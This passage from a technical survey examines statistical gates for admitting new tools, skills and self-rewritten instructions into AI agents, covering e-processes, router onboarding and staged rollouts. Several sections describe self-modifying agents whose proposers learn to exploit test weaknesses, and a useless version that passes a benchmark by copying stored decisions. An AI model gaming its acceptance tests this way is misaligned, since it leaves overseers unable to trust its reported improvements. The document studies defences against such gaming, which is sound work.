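| No limit on stable regressions | −6.4 points | 9 of 9 |
| No validation tasks | −5.1 points | 8 of 9 |
| One run instead of three | −4.6 points | 8 of 9 |
| No comparison with past results | −3.5 points | 8 of 9 |

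The limit on regressions thus improved the final score as well as protecting old tasks. But it often misses partial damage, because a task that falls from certain success to a 50% chance of success counts as a stable regression only one time in eight. Feng and colleagues found no stable regressions among 27 admitted edits to specialists on ALFWorld, but eight of those edits caused at least one failure on a previously reliable task.

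The gates therefore test different things, and only one of them tests the company's floor with an allowance for chance:

| Gate | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Average rule | Superiority over all tasks, with no allowance for chance |
| SAGE (Wang and colleagues) | Superiority over all tasks, with an allowance for chance; the cap on regressions has none |
| ESCROW (Shu and colleagues) | Non-inferiority in each category, with no allowance for chance |
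| Slice-wise certification (Zhang and colleagues) | Non-inferiority in each category, with an allowance for chance |
| SRT (Yi and colleagues) | Specific behaviours, not an average |
| EvoMoSkill, for new specialists (Feng and colleagues) | Superiority on the specialist's own tasks, confirmed by repeated runs; a separate limit on stable regressions |

### From edited skills to added tools

The researchers tested all of these gates except slice-wise certification on written skills. A paired test needs only two configurations, a set of tasks and a score for each result, so the statistics apply directly to tools, though the choice of tasks is harder to transfer.

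ESCROW first samples old cases that depend on the edited skill, and EvoMoSkill runs its paired test on the tasks meant for the new specialist. But a tool in a shared context can worsen performance on tasks that never call it, so the replay has to include every kind of task the system handles. For the refund tool, the replay has to include account questions as well as refunds.

SRT has a larger gap because it admits a new skill without any test, as the skill has no past runs to write tests from. An operator could close part of this gap by running all the existing skills' tests with the new tool present. SRT already runs a similar check when it deletes a skill, testing whether the remaining skills still pass the deleted skill's tests.

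Testing skills separately can also miss failures in components that skills share. In another experiment, Yi and colleagues changed the required inputs of a tool that two skills used. Testing the two skills together caught 68% of the regressions that their separate tests had missed. With groups of five connected skills, the figure fell to 52%.

Replaying a tool call can also have real consequences. If the support company runs 1,000 old refund requests through the new tool, the tool may pay 1,000 customers a second time. Stored replies from the old tools would avoid this for the old configuration, but the new tool has none, so the company needs test accounts that behave like real ones and can be reset after every run. Even then, some damage is hard to detect. SRT was much less accurate on irreversible actions than on ordinary edits, so a tool that can pay money or delete records needs limits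 on what it may do, whatever its score in the replay.

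## Tests that survive repeated checks and many candidates

A paired test's stated error rate holds when the operator tests one candidate and checks the results once. But an operator who keeps adding tools will test many candidates and check results while the tests are still running. Suppose the support company tests 50 tools at the 5% level, and none is better than what it already has. On average, 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 of them will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

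Checking results early adds more errors. Suppose the company recalculates the exact McNemar test, the coin-toss comparison of wins and regressions, after every task on which the old and new configurations differ. It admits a tool as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. A tool exactly as good as the old configuration then has about a 10% chance of passing within the first 20 differing tasks. Fifty such tools would produce about five false acceptances instead of 2.5. If the company never stopped checking, all 50 would eventually pass.

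### A bet against "no better"

An e-process replaces the p-value with a bet against the claim that the candidate is no better. The company starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each differing task, it stakes a fraction λ of its current wealth on the new configuration. A win multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ and a loss by 1 − λ. If the candidate is no better, a win has a probability of at most 1/2, so the average factor is at most

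½(1 + λ) + ½(1 − λ) = 1.

In general, an e-process is a sequence of non-negative numbers E_0 = 1, E_1, E_2, … with one property: if the claim is true, the expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester decides to stop. Ville's inequality then states that

P(E_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

Suppose the tester stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and this happens with probability p. The average wealth at stopping is then at least 20p. That average cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20. This limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 during the test, so the company can check the results after each task and stop when it likes. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

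With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, a test with one early loss could go as follows:

| Differing task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | win | win | loss | win | win | win | win | win | win | win | win |
| Wealth | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

The wealth passes 20 on the eleventh task, so the company can admit the tool. Without the loss, eight wins would have been enough. A McNemar test planned for exactly eight differing tasks would pass with seven wins and one loss, so a test that allows stopping at any time needs somewhat more evidence.

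The stake also affects which improvements the test can detect. At λ = 0.5, wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the differing tasks, so the test will usually miss a tool that wins 60%, even though it is better than the old configuration. With a stake of 0.2, the test would detect that tool, though slowly. A tester who doesn't know what win rate to expect can divide the initial wealth among several stakes, since the sum of several fair bets is also fair.

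### PACE

In June 2026, ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applied this bet to agents that rewrite their own instructions. Such agents commonly use the average rule, here called greedy acceptance. PACE replaces it with the following procedure:

1. A language model proposes a change to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts tasks from the test set with the old and the new instructions. Tasks with the same result drop out.
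3. After each differing task, PACE updates the wealth with λ = 0.5.
4. It accepts the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

The main experiments used small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics and reused the same 40 test problems for every decision. A separate set of 120 problems, which the acceptance rule did not use, showed whether an accepted change had helped. In one setting, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, real improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, greedy acceptance made 3.4 changes per run, and 42% of them brought no gain on the separate problems. PACE made only the one real improvement. Accuracy rose by about 57 points under both rules.

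A sensitivity study varied α from 0.01 to 0.10 and the test set from 20 to 80 problems. PACE's false-acceptance rate was 0% in every case, while the greedy rule's was between 33% and 53%. But the available gain was 57 points, which is easy to detect. When the planted instruction did less harm, PACE gained 14 of the 18 available points. The greedy rule gained all 18, though 17% of its acceptances were false.

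In the noisy setting, no large improvement was available, and the agent's answers varied randomly between runs. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. Held-out accuracy fell by 4.9 points for the smallest model and 3.1 points for the middle one, and did not change for the largest. The middle model's results varied too much over three runs to rule out chance. PACE made at most one change in three runs, and accuracy stayed close to its starting level. A paired test of fixed size did about as well, so this experiment supports testing in general more than it supports e-processes.

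PACE removes the extra error from early checks, but its guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so 50 useless tools can still produce up to 2.5 false acceptances on average. ZayxShawn tried a correction across rounds but dropped it because it sometimes missed the real improvement.

### One error allowance for an unlimited series

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and give the whole series of tests a single error allowance, δ. Test number k may use only a part of it, for example

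α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)).

These parts never add up to more than δ, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the intermediate terms cancel in the sum. If each test's chance of wrongly accepting a change, given everything that happened before it, is at most its part of δ, then the probability of ever accepting a change that is no improvement is at most δ. This holds even if the proposals depend on earlier results, in any way. Rejected candidates and interrupted tests also use up their parts.

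For δ = 0.05 and a stake of 0.5, the requirements grow as follows:

| Test number | Error level | Wealth needed | Wins needed if there is no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 19 |
| 50 | 0.00002 | 51,000 | 27 |

Wealth multiplies, so the 50th candidate needs less than three times as many wins as the first. But the schedule becomes a serious obstacle when the test set cannot grow. Wu, Yin and colleagues calculated its effect for a change that wins 55% of tasks and loses 45%, with at most 512 tasks per test. Their test accepts the change 28.7% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level of the tenth test. Even the best possible test at that level, with the same task limit, would accept it at most 14.6% of the time.

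They also simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposals for configuring a numerical method. When a quick screen on eight tasks was the only test, 76.5% of the series accepted at least one change that was no improvement. With the shared allowance, none did, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. Separate tests at 5% each also made no errors, used fewer evaluations than the shared allowance and reached a slightly higher final success rate.

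In a second set of simulations, the shared allowance cut the proportion of series with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and final performance was lower because the stricter tests also rejected useful changes. The shared allowance therefore protects against long runs of bad candidates, and is more valuable for a company that expects many harmful tools than it was in these simulations.

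### Candidates that adapt to the tests

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built on this scheme in July 2026. The framework, SEA, runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and records each decision in a certificate, together with the error allowance it used. It accepts a change if

(lower bound on the average gain) − εW ≥ −(tolerated loss).

W measures how far apart the two versions' rewards are, and ε measures how strongly a change in the agent affects the conditions it later faces. The error level of test k is proportional to 1/(k log²(k + 1)).

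The proofs for SEA's components assume that tasks, scores and candidates come from outside the system. In a self-modifying agent, the proposer learns from earlier verdicts and may find changes that exploit weaknesses in the tests. Each accepted change also alters the conditions of the next test. Sengupta leaves open whether the error guarantee still holds under these two effects. The correction for the second effect requires a known limit on ε. Sengupta also left this gate out of the live software-engineering experiments because it took too long, so those experiments do not test it.

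A support company would see the second effect if a good refund tool encouraged customers to ask for refunds. An earlier verdict would then be based on a mix of tasks that no longer exists.

The company can remedy the first effect if it can obtain new test tasks after it has finalized the candidate. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) explain why a permanent benchmark is not enough. In their extreme example, a useless new version passes the benchmark because it copies a sound method's decisions on every stored case, but it makes the wrong decision on all other data where no real effect exists.

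Continual validation freezes each proposed version and then simulates new data for it. It gives the rth update a share of the total error allowance proportional to 1/r². It was tested in October 2026 on two AI analysts, one judging whether two drug products are equivalent and the other whether to launch a product feature. The goal was to keep an analyst from claiming a non-existent effect in more than 5% of cases.

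Without validation, the false-claim rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. Validation kept them at or below 4.5%, and the analysts retained 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects they would have had with an ideal choice of valid updates. A fixed benchmark passed a faulty drug analyst in 20% of runs but rejected every faulty version of the product analyst.

The proof applies only to data that resemble the simulated scenarios. The drug analysts exceeded 5% in a few untested scenarios, reaching 5.8% at most. Clinical datasets are easier to simulate than angry customers, so a support system would more often need new real tasks.

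### Paying less for each verdict

New tasks cost money to run and score. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, a method that reduces the number of runs by reusing scores. BranchCert compares a batch of candidates with one shared old version on a fixed set of tasks. It goes through the tasks in random order and pays for each of the old version's scores only once. Its confidence bounds account for the set being finite, so they tighten as fewer tasks remain. BranchCert returns a qualifying candidate, a finding that none qualifies, or no decision if the money runs out.

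BranchCert also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict each candidate's result on each task, and then tests only the difference between the actual and predicted results. A bad prediction increases the number of runs needed but doesn't invalidate the verdict, provided that BranchCert finalizes the prediction before drawing the random order.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested BranchCert on six series in which a language model rewrote its own instructions for eight rounds. To qualify, a candidate had to gain at least 2 points on mathematics and lose at most 2 points on general knowledge. BranchCert read 19.4% of all scores on average and made no wrong decision in 384 replays. A rule that assumed the worst about every unread score needed 39.9%. Greedy checks on 3, 10 or 30 tasks per subject accepted an unqualified candidate in 58% to 79% of replays.

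These verdicts concern the fixed task set, so they don't rule out overfitting to it. On 500 new mathematics tasks, though, the final instructions still scored 4.9 points higher on average than the first ones. Reusing stored scores also keeps any chance errors in them. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues reran one round, about 6% of the new scores differed from the stored ones, even with random sampling switched off.

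Human labels may cost more than runs. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proposes labeling only the tasks on which the two versions' outputs differ, because identical outputs on a task must get the same score. If the versions disagree on less than 4% of tasks, the new one cannot be more than 4 points worse, and the company needs no labels. Otherwise, the number of labels needed grows with ρ²/ε², where ρ is the disagreement rate and ε the tolerated loss.

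In Balachandran's experiments with classifiers, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. The harder cases took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when every sampled task was labelled. This reduction disappears for written replies because two versions rarely produce the same wording.

A language model can judge such replies cheaply, but it makes mistakes. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use a judge's predictions and correct them with human labels. Their method, SOLD, draws one task x at a time and calculates

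Z = μ + (Y − m(x))/r(x).

Y is the human verdict, which is 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The judge's prediction of Y is m(x), and μ is the average prediction over all tasks. r(x) is how often SOLD picks this task compared with uniform sampling. If the judge overrates the new version by 3 points on average, the second term averages −0.03 and cancels the error. An e-process then bets on Z.

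Zhou and colleagues show that requesting labels mainly where the judge is unsure can backfire. A task with a confident prediction then has a very small r(x), so one surprising label would produce a huge negative Z. The bet must stay small to allow for such a label, even if none ever appears. SOLD therefore picks each task with probability at least proportional to how far its result could fall below the prediction.

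In simulations, labelling the uncertain tasks took 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD on average. In a test on multiple-choice questions with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, Balachandran's method took 6.7 times as many labels as SOLD, while uniform sampling with SOLD's judge correction took 1.4 times as many, so most of the saving came from the correction. In some simulations, overconfident judges nearly doubled the number of labels needed unless SOLD recalibrated them, but the guarantee holds even with a poor judge.

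The three methods protect against different errors:

| Method | Evidence for each new version | What the verdict covers | Allowance for many versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual validation (Sun and colleagues) | New simulated data | Data like the simulated scenarios | Built in |
| BranchCert (Wang, Zhu and colleagues) | Some new scores, plus all earlier ones | The fixed task set | Built in |
| SOLD (Zhou and colleagues) | Judge predictions and some human labels | The fixed pool of tasks | Needs a separate correction |

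### From "better" to "not much worse"

To test for its floor instead of an improvement, the company bets against the claim that the candidate loses 0.04 or more. Let D be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for the same result. The wealth after each task is then multiplied by

1 + λ(D + 0.04).

If the claim is true, D + 0.04 averages zero or less, so Ville's inequality still applies. With λ = 0.4, a win multiplies wealth by 1.416, a loss by 0.616 and a tie by 1.016. Ties now count as evidence against the claim because they make a large average loss less plausible.

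Suppose the two configurations get different results on 10% of tasks. At α = 0.05, the average growth of the logarithm of wealth gives these rough numbers of tasks:

| True quality of the candidate | To show that it is better (λ = 0.2) | To show that it loses less than 0.04 (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points better | 1,500 | 190 |
| Equal | Passes only by error | 400 |
| 1 point worse | Passes only by error | 900 |

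The margin thus greatly reduces the number of tasks needed to approve a good tool, but it also lets in slightly worse ones. With the shared error allowance, the equal candidate would need about 500 tasks if proposed first and about 1,450 if proposed fiftieth.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) combines a margin with a less strict error target. Its gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that lose at least the margin, rather than the chance of accepting any such change, so each acceptance allows looser tests later. TRUST also requires more evidence from reused tasks to correct for the bias that reuse introduces. With the default settings, the margin falls from 10 points to 8 when a test consists entirely of reused tasks. The correction is valid only if it is at least as large as the bias, which Gao and colleagues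 cannot measure exactly.

They compared five gates over 30 rounds on three benchmarks with two language models. The table gives averages over the six benchmark-model pairs. "Largest fall" means the biggest drop from an earlier level during a run.

| Gate | Accepted changes that were no improvement | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain, points | Largest fall, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 | 5.0 |
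| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding bound | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein bound | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 | 0.05 |

TRUST rejected about six in seven good candidates and still ended highest, because a few large improvements provided most of the gain. Greedy acceptance finished only slightly lower, but it fell by an average of 5 points along the way, more than the support company would tolerate. With the 200 validation tasks available, the two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine met their error target mainly by accepting almost nothing.

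TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its good results. Its settings allow up to 30% of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more. When Gao and colleagues varied the margin in one setting, a wider margin let through more good and more bad candidates, and the final gain stopped rising beyond a certain width.

Balachandran shows how to divide an error allowance so that, with high probability, no certificate in an unlimited series is false. A true certificate can still allow a small loss, and these losses can add up, so the company has to test every candidate against the original configuration. This takes more tasks as the system changes, because more results differ from the original's. If they differ on 20% of tasks instead of 10%, approving an equally good candidate takes about 760 tasks instead of 400, even with the stake reduced to account for the difference.

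## How live routers bring in new models

After a candidate passes every test on stored tasks, it still has to handle live ones. Several routers for language models can add a new model while running. They limit the new model's cost or traffic, but few limit how far quality may fall.

### Twenty forced calls

ParetoBandit, an open-source router from April 2026, lets an operator register a model without a restart. For each request, the router predicts every model's quality from 26 numbers that describe the prompt. It adds an exploration bonus, subtracts a penalty based on the model's price, and uses the model with the highest score. The penalty rises when recent spending exceeds a set ceiling in dollars per request and falls when spending is below it.

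ParetoBandit's exploration bonus is so small that a new model might never get a request once the router has settled on its existing models. The router therefore sends the new model 20 requests unconditionally, then applies its usual selection rule.

The developers tested this by adding Gemini 2.5 Flash to a pool of three models whose prices ranged from $0.00003 to $0.015 per request. They used 1,824 test prompts and made 20 random runs at each of four budget levels. When the new model was good and cheap, the router adopted it in all 80 runs, within about 142 requests. It settled at about 4% of traffic under tight budgets and 10% under loose ones. When it was good but expensive, tight budgets kept it out. When it was bad and cheap, the router rejected it in every run. Exploration took about 1% of the requests after the addition.

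This test used answers that the developers had collected from all the models beforehand, with no customers involved. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, had given each answer a fixed score, whereas real feedback arrives late, varies and is often missing. Feedback also depends on who judges. Two other judge models ranked the three original models in the same order as DeepSeek-R1, but agreed with it on the best model for only about half of the individual prompts.

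When the only feedback is success or failure, twenty calls are also too few to distinguish a tool that resolves 60% of tasks from one that resolves 80%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±0.30 on the estimated success rate at δ = 0.05.

The regret bounds for the underlying algorithms do not cover ParetoBandit. Their proofs require a bonus wide enough to make the upper bound a true confidence bound, but ParetoBandit multiplies the bonus by 0.01 because that worked best in tuning. It also gives old results less weight over time, which the standard proofs do not allow for. Other routers make similar adjustments. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) derives a router with a constraint on user satisfaction, but multiplies the theoretical confidence radius by 0.005 in its experiments. The evidence on whether the constraint held is empirical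 and comes from simulations and 100 real queries with five models.

### What a quality floor would add

ParetoBandit's ceiling limits spending, so all 20 forced calls could fail without breaking any rule. Suppose the support company wants to make the same 20 calls under its loss budget and allows for the possibility that every one fails. If the old configuration has handled D tasks by then, the floor requires

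0.80D ≥ 0.76(D + 20),

which gives D ≥ 380. The company can save up for 380 tasks and then make the 20 calls in a row, or make one call after every 19 default tasks. Either way, the forced phase ends at task 400 instead of task 20. As with the first trials under Conservative UCB, the company can do this without knowing its baseline.

At 1,000 tasks a day, the delay for the whole system is less than half a day. If refunds have their own floor, the company needs 380 default refunds, which would take nearly four days. Five new tools would need 1,900 default tasks in total. The budget check also has to continue after the forced calls, because ParetoBandit's ordinary rule could then send many more tasks to a tool that was merely lucky in its first 20.

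The developers suggest reversing the price mechanism so that it tracks quality against a floor and minimises cost. This would be a weaker safeguard than a loss budget, because it reacts only after average quality has moved. In the tests, average cost exceeded a binding ceiling by up to about 4%. If quality fell below a floor of 0.76 by the same percentage, the success rate would be about 0.73.

### Choosing the deployed set in stages

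Some operators can keep only a few models running at once, so a newcomer may have to replace an existing model. Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, designed an algorithm for this case called StageRoute. It divides a run of T queries into K stages and works at two speeds:

1. At the start of a stage, it chooses up to M models to deploy. It values each model at the upper confidence bound of its quality and the lower confidence bound of its cost, and looks for the best mix within an average cost limit and a maximum share of queries for each model.
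2. During the stage, it recalculates the best mix of the deployed models for every query, draws one model from that mix and updates its bounds with the result.

A model left out at the start of a stage cannot return until the next one. If N models arrive over the whole run, regret is at most of order

√(MKT log(NT/δ)) + NT/(MK).

The first term is the loss from learning to route among the deployed models. The second, which Li and Li call the model-discovery bottleneck, is the loss from good new models having to wait for a slot. More stages shrink the second term but increase the first. With K near T^(1/3) and M near N^(2/3), the total grows like N^(1/3)T^(2/3).

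Li and Li also prove that no algorithm can do better than order T^(2/3) in the worst case, even if it can redeploy before every query and keep all models running. In their proof, a different model is slightly better than the rest in each period, and the period ends before any algorithm could reliably identify that model.

A simulation ran StageRoute on 36,497 queries from RouterBench, a public set of answers and costs for 11 models. It started with five models, added one every 5,000 queries and allowed five to be deployed at a time. StageRoute tried each new model and soon settled on nearly the same set as an oracle given every model's true averages. Its regret stayed well below that of a greedy rule and of random deployment. Of the stage lengths tested, 1,000 queries worked best, close to the 1,100 that the theory suggests for a run of this size. The bounds were again much narrower than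 in the proof, because the simulation set a width parameter to 0.1, while in the proof it is of order log(NT/δ), about 16 here.

Low regret against the best possible set of models does not guarantee the old system's performance. StageRoute favours uncertain models because they might be excellent, and it can drop a reliable model for a whole stage to make room for them. A company that needs to keep its success rate above a floor would have to reserve a permanent slot for the old configuration. It could then restrict unproven models with the caps on each model's share of queries, which Li and Li included to handle suppliers' rate limits. If the caps for unproven models add up to 5% and the old configuration handles the rest, the expected success rate stays at or above the floor.

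### Scoring candidates before they join

Bao and colleagues avoid forced live calls by testing every candidate offline. In OrcaRouter, each of the ten models answers the same 5,000 stored prompts, and the router fits a separate regression for each model to predict that model's reward from the prompt. An operator can therefore add a model by running only the new one on the 5,000 prompts, without changing the predictions for the others.

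The operator then chooses between two modes. In the frozen mode, the router always uses the model with the highest predicted reward. In the other mode, it keeps an exploration bonus and learns from each live result, so it can adapt to changes in traffic but may give some customers worse answers.

On the RouterArena benchmark, the frozen router scored 72.08 out of 100, compared with 70.31 for the best single model and 80.72 for an oracle. The pool stayed the same, so the score does not show how well adding a model works. When testers rephrased a prompt, the router chose a different model 16.7% of the time. A rule for near-ties cut this to 2.4% but lowered the score by 0.86 points. A new model whose predicted rewards are close to those of existing models could therefore gain or lose tasks because of how a prompt is worded.

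Scoring a new model on the full set of prompts is expensive, and several routers add models with fewer scored answers. *Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) reports 12 additions in which scoring 211 to 2,200 of the new model's answers, about a tenth of the full set, was mostly enough to keep routing quality competitive, though the router had to be retrained each time. *Federate the Router* (2026) adds three withheld models after scoring them on 10% of each client's prompts, and trains only the part of the router for the new models.

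*LatentRouter* (2026) shows how quickly the benefit levels off. Its router represents each model with a profile computed from a few examples. The table gives the average score across benchmarks after one withheld model rejoined the pool.

| Scored examples of the new model | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.771 |
| 16 | 0.781 |
| 64 | 0.789 |
| 128 | 0.793 |
| All available | 0.801 |

These experiments used only established models, so they did not test how routers handle faulty or deceptive ones. They also measured average quality, which can hide losses on tasks that the old pool had handled well. For an unknown tool, even 128 pass/fail results leave a margin of error of ±0.12 on its estimated success rate.

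A router can also start from offline scores and correct them with live results. In another ParetoBandit experiment, the router started with estimates for its three original models. Estimates based on only one subject, such as mathematics, still gave lower regret than starting with none. Estimates that reversed the ranking of the best and worst models raised median regret by 37% when the router weighted them like 1,000 observations, but had almost no effect at a weight of 10. An operator who starts from a supplier's own benchmark figures should therefore give them little weight.

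*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes an algorithm that uses separate estimators for live rewards and model-predicted rewards, and adjusts how it combines them. If the predictions are poor, its worst-case regret is comparable to that of a router that ignores them. The algorithm can still incur early losses, as ordinary UCB can.

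### A calibrated limit on lost answers

Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, limit the loss of quality directly. Their router sends a query to a cheap model if a small classifier, called the gate, classifies this as safe, and to an expensive model otherwise. They count a violation only when the cheap model is wrong and the expensive one would have been right, because using the cheap model loses no quality when both are wrong.

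To set the gate's threshold, they run both models on a calibration set of stored queries. For each possible threshold, they count the violations among the queries the gate would send to the cheap model and compute an exact upper confidence bound on the violation rate. They use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none qualifies, every query goes to the expensive model.

The test used Mixtral 8x7B as the cheap model and GPT-4 as the expensive one. On school mathematics, with a 30% limit on violations, the calibrated router sent 36.7% of queries to Mixtral, and 28.0% of those were violations. With a threshold tuned the usual way, without a confidence bound, the router sent 59.6% to Mixtral and exceeded the limit, with 31.7% violations. On general knowledge, with a 20% limit, the calibrated router sent 90.3% of queries to Mixtral with 19.1% violations, and costs fell by 87%.

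For the support company, the new configuration replaces the cheap model and the old configuration replaces the expensive one, so a violation is a regression. If at most 4% of the tasks sent to the new configuration are regressions, the overall success rate cannot fall by more than 4 points, however many tasks the new configuration handles. The company doesn't need to know its baseline rate, because both configurations attempt the same calibration tasks. With a threshold fixed in advance and an error probability of 10%, 57 calibration tasks with no regressions would be enough, as would 200 tasks with four.

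The limits in the experiments were far looser. On the mathematics problems, violations amounted to about 10% of all queries, and on general knowledge to about 17%. Whether a strict limit is achievable depends on the gate. Let π be the share of tasks that are safe to hand over and v the limit. The gate has to pass safe tasks at least

C = (1 − π)(1 − v)/(πv)

times as often as unsafe ones. With a limit of 4%, C is about 1.3 if the new configuration causes regressions on 5% of tasks, and 6 if it causes them on 20%. Uddin and Bauer found that a simple gate typically fails when C is above 2.

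Searching over thresholds weakens the guarantee because each additional threshold is another chance to pass by luck. This remains a problem even if, as Uddin and Bauer argue, violations fell almost steadily as the threshold rose. They also mention a stricter search that starts at the highest threshold and moves down, which would keep the error probability as stated if it stopped at the first failure.

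The limit applies to the average over all tasks sent to the cheap model, so refund tasks alone could still exceed it. It also depends on live queries resembling the calibration set. All failures are treated alike, so if the old configuration fails to issue a refund and the new one pays the wrong customer, this doesn't count as a violation because both are wrong.

### Staged release

Software companies have long released changes in steps. In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of live requests while customers see only the old version's answers. This tests the new version on current traffic, but, as in a replay test, the company has to block the new version's actions, such as refunds. A canary release then gives the new version a small share of real traffic. If error rates or other measures cross a threshold, the company rolls back the release by sending all traffic to the old version.

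Operators of AI agents have adopted this practice. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes support agents whose new versions start with 1% to 5% of traffic while the developers watch customer ratings, errors and transfers to human staff. The developers also run all their tests before changing the underlying model. The support company's floor allows up to 5% from the first task, so these shares are within its limit.

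Monitoring can also catch harm that the reward doesn't measure. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends automatic rollback after alerts about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool calls.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires a canary to have a stop condition and a named authority who can stop it. If the new version changes during the canary, as can happen with routers that keep updating themselves, the changed version counts as a new candidate unless a separate method covers the learning. A rollback restores the configuration but does not recover money the tool has already paid out, so the operator needs a separate procedure for that.

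*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that traffic may be shifting while an operator compares two models. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair for that period, but the version that does better in a holiday week may not do better a month later.

### Setting the next share of traffic

Many companies increase the new version's share of users on a fixed schedule. Apple's App Store, for instance, spreads an update over seven days. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) calculates each step from the results so far. The company sets a limit on total loss and an accepted probability δ of exceeding it. The method divides δ among the stages. At each stage, it gives the new version as many users as it can while keeping the predicted chance of exceeding the limit within that stage's part of δ. The new version never gets more than half the users, the share at which the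 comparison is most precise.

Suppose the support company accepts a total loss of 40 resolved tasks over ten daily stages of 1,000 tasks, with δ = 0.05. Each stage then gets a risk of about 0.5%, which corresponds to 2.57 standard deviations. The company is confident that the old configuration resolves 80%. It expects the same of the new tool, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The first day's number of trials, m, has to satisfy

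2.57 √(0.04m² + 0.32m) ≤ 40.

The term 0.04m² reflects uncertainty about the tool's true rate, and 0.32m reflects chance in the individual outcomes. The largest solution is m = 73 tasks. If the tool resolves 66 of them, the method gives it the maximum of 500 tasks on the second day, but if it resolves 29, it gets only 3.

The protection depends on the company's prior belief. The company assumes a distribution under which a tool that resolves nothing is almost impossible, so the protection does not cover that case. Such a tool would lose 58 tasks on the first day, more than the whole budget. Conservative UCB does not rely on this assumption. To be safe against the worst case, the company would have to start with at most 50 tasks.

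Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations for each of several outcome distributions. With an accepted risk of 5%, about 1.2% of runs exhausted the budget. The method predicts each stage from earlier ones, so it failed when the new version kept getting worse from stage to stage. When a release started badly and then improved, holding back part of the budget for later stages led to a faster rollout. Data scientists at LinkedIn had chosen a similar schedule for a real six-stage release without setting an explicit budget.

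The baseline can be unknown here because the users who stay on the old version provide a current estimate of it. The proof assumes that one user's treatment does not affect another's result.

### Stopping a bad release early

Even when a share looks safe in advance, operators still need a rule for when to stop. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes one developed at Netflix. The rule compares whole distributions, because an average can hide a rise in extreme values. For example, a new version might start most films as quickly as before but make users with slow connections wait much longer.

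The method draws a confidence band around each version's observed distribution. With δ/2 as the error probability for each version, the half-width after n observations is

0.85 √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(3224/δ))/n).

The bands remain valid at all times, so developers can check them after every observation. The test raises an alarm as soon as the bands separate anywhere in the harmful direction. It accepts the new version once the largest plausible harm is below a chosen tolerance. That tolerance also determines the maximum number of observations the test can need.

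In one case at Netflix, the test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to find a bug that prevented playback. The earlier tests, designed for a single check at the end, would have taken 30 minutes or more.

The support company has far less traffic. Its results are simply successes and failures, so the bands reduce to bounds on the two failure rates. If the new tool resolves 40% of tasks, the old configuration resolves 80% and the observed rates match these, an alarm at δ = 0.05 comes as follows:

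| Share for the new tool | Trials before the alarm | All tasks by then | Resolved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | 5,800 | 23 |
| 5% | 73 | 1,460 | 29 |
| 50% | 194 | 388 | 78 |

Sending a small share of traffic to the new version harms fewer customers, because the many results from the old version narrow its confidence band, but the alarm takes longer. Approving a good tool takes much longer than raising an alarm. If both versions are equally good and the tolerance is 0.04, the test needs about 20,300 tasks for each version, or 41 days with traffic split evenly. The paired test on stored tasks needed about 400 tasks.

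## Tools that change after admission

Trial results no longer apply once the supplier replaces the model behind a tool, moves it to cheaper hardware or rewrites its instructions.

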